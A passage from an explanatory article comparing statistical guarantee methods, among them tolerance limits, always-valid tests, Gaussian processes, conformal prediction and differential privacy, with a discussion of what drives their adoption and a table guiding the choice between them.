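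The engineers draw the inputs themselves, so independence holds by design. The limit is somewhat cautious, because the highest of 59 results lies, on average, above 98.3% of possible results. But the theorem applies only to the simulation. If the simulation leaves out an important physical process or the input distributions are wrong, the real temperature could be higher far more often than 5% of the time. Regulators therefore also have to check the simulation against experiments.

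### Tests that stay valid under continuous monitoring

Companies often compare two versions of a web page by showing each visitor one of them at random. If staff check an ordinary 5% test ten times during the experiment and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. An *always-valid test* keeps this chance below 5% however often they check.

A company comparing versions A and B can use the same betting argument as the conformal monitors for detecting drift. Suppose each visitor is equally likely to see either version. If the version makes no difference to anyone, each sale is equally likely to come from either group. The analyst starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 for each sale from B and by 0.8 for each sale from A. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 in that case is at most 5%. After 60 sales from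 B and 30 from A, the capital is about 70, so the company can stop and conclude that the version matters.

The main drawback of always-valid tests is that they usually need more visitors to detect a given effect than a test with one planned check at the end. Here too, the company controls whether the assumption holds, because it assigns the visitors. The testing company Optimizely added always-valid tests to its product in 2015, and Netflix engineers described in 2024 how they use them to catch faulty software releases early.

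### Bayesian and Gaussian-process intervals

A Bayesian interval is only as reliable as its model and prior. To predict numerical values, engineers often use a *Gaussian process*, which assumes that the values at any group of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Its main setting, the length scale, determines how quickly the correlation between two values falls as their inputs move apart. Geologists use Gaussian processes to map ore deposits from drill samples, and engineers use them to approximate slow simulations.

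The intervals widen farther from the data and can be informative with only 20 or 30 measurements, too few for a stable conformal threshold. Exact calculation becomes slow with many thousands of cases, because it takes about a thousand times as long with ten times as much data.

A wrong length scale can make the intervals far too narrow. Suppose the correlation at distance d is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), and an engineer has one exact measurement at distance 1 from the new input. If the true length scale ℓ is 1 but the engineer assumes 2, the nominal 90% interval contains the true value only 64% of the time. Fitting the length scale to data reduces this risk, but a distribution-free guarantee would still require conformal calibration on extra measurements.

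### Does uptake follow outside demand?

Nuclear safety provides the clearest support for this explanation. Wilks published the mathematics in 1941, but it became much more useful in 1988, when US rules began to allow realistic accident simulations if the analysis accounted for uncertainty. Operators then needed a defensible way to derive a statement of probability from a limited number of simulation runs.

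The census supports it in a different way. A legal duty of confidentiality helped bring in differential privacy, and a policy change then removed it, though the theorem had not changed. BEA had researched noise infusion and "was poised to go that route" when the order disallowed it, so the agency turned to rounding and grouping. The confidentiality laws still apply, but they require protection rather than proof of it, so agencies can try to comply in other ways.

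Companies' online experiments are evidence against the explanation that outside demand drives the adoption of guarantees. No regulator requires an always-valid test for a web page, but businesses adopted these tests because false alarms cost them money and staff wanted to look at results early. Chrome also began using differential privacy without a law that required that guarantee, though public concern about privacy probably mattered. If every customer's wish counts as outside demand, the explanation becomes almost impossible to refute. Conformal prediction also has uses without a clear mandate, such as choosing molecules to dock and rejecting unfamiliar data in the sepsis system at UCSD.

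Demand for a guarantee is also not enough if the method can't provide it. Aviation authorities want evidence that neural networks are safe, but verification tools still struggle with large networks and broad conditions.

Control over the random step explains some of the pattern. Statisticians draw the privacy noise, nuclear engineers draw the simulation inputs, and companies randomly assign visitors to web pages, so each can make the main assumption true. Users of randomized smoothing can do this too, but the method has little documented use, perhaps because it takes a lot of computation and certifies only small changes. Gaussian processes are widely used even though their assumptions are often doubtful.

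The strength of a method's theorem therefore seems to predict its uptake poorly. Formal verification gives the strongest guarantee of all these methods, while the census used a privacy limit that was formally very weak. A better predictor may be whether someone already has a serious problem that the method solves with acceptable drawbacks. An outside demand can create such a problem. This comparison covers few cases and probably overstates the role of regulators, because regulated uses leave more public records than private ones.

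### Comparison and guide

| Method | Promise | Main assumption | Data or computing need | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | The set contains the true answer with a chosen probability | Exchangeable cases | Preferably hundreds of labelled calibration cases | Molecule screening; a related check in a hospital sepsis system |
| Differential privacy | One person's record has a limited effect on the output | Correct noise and accounting | Enough people for useful statistics despite the noise | 2020 US census; data collection by Google and Apple |
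| Randomized smoothing | Small changes to an input can't alter the answer | Changes stay within the certified size | Thousands of model runs per input | Mainly research |
| Formal verification | A condition holds throughout an input region | The mathematical model matches the running software | No data, but potentially enormous computation | Competitions and research with industry |
| PAC-Bayes | Average error stays below a limit | Independent cases and a prior chosen without them | Training data only, but often a great deal | Research |
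| Tolerance limit | At least a stated share of results falls below a value, with stated confidence | Independent draws | 59 runs for 95% with 95% confidence | Nuclear accident analysis |
| Always-valid test | Repeated checks don't raise the false-alarm rate | Random assignment | More cases than a single planned test | Online experiments and software releases |
| Gaussian process | The interval has the stated probability | The model and prior are right | Can work with a few dozen cases | Mapping ore deposits and approximating simulations |

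The choice should depend on the question the user has to answer. Conformal prediction is the natural method for finding which answers could be right for the next case, provided that new cases resemble the calibration set. A tolerance limit gives a direct answer to how high a simulated temperature could go. An always-valid test is suited to deciding whether an experiment can stop now.

To limit what someone could learn about a patient from published material, the user needs differential privacy, because a coverage guarantee doesn't address privacy. Smoothing or verification can be used to check whether a small change to an input could alter the output, and verification is worth trying first if the network is small. For estimating how often a model will be wrong on average, a fresh test set is normally better than a PAC-Bayes bound. When there are very few measurements and the physics is well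 understood, a Gaussian process may be the only practical way to get a useful interval.

A system may need several of these guarantees, and adding one doesn't automatically strengthen another. If the hospital smooths its skin-lesion classifier to protect it from tampering, it has to recalculate the conformal threshold, because the smoothed classifier gives different scores. The new threshold guarantees coverage for untampered photographs from the same population as the calibration photographs. Smoothing protects only the classifier's single answer, so covering tampered photographs would require a method that also limits how much tampering can change the nonconformity scores.
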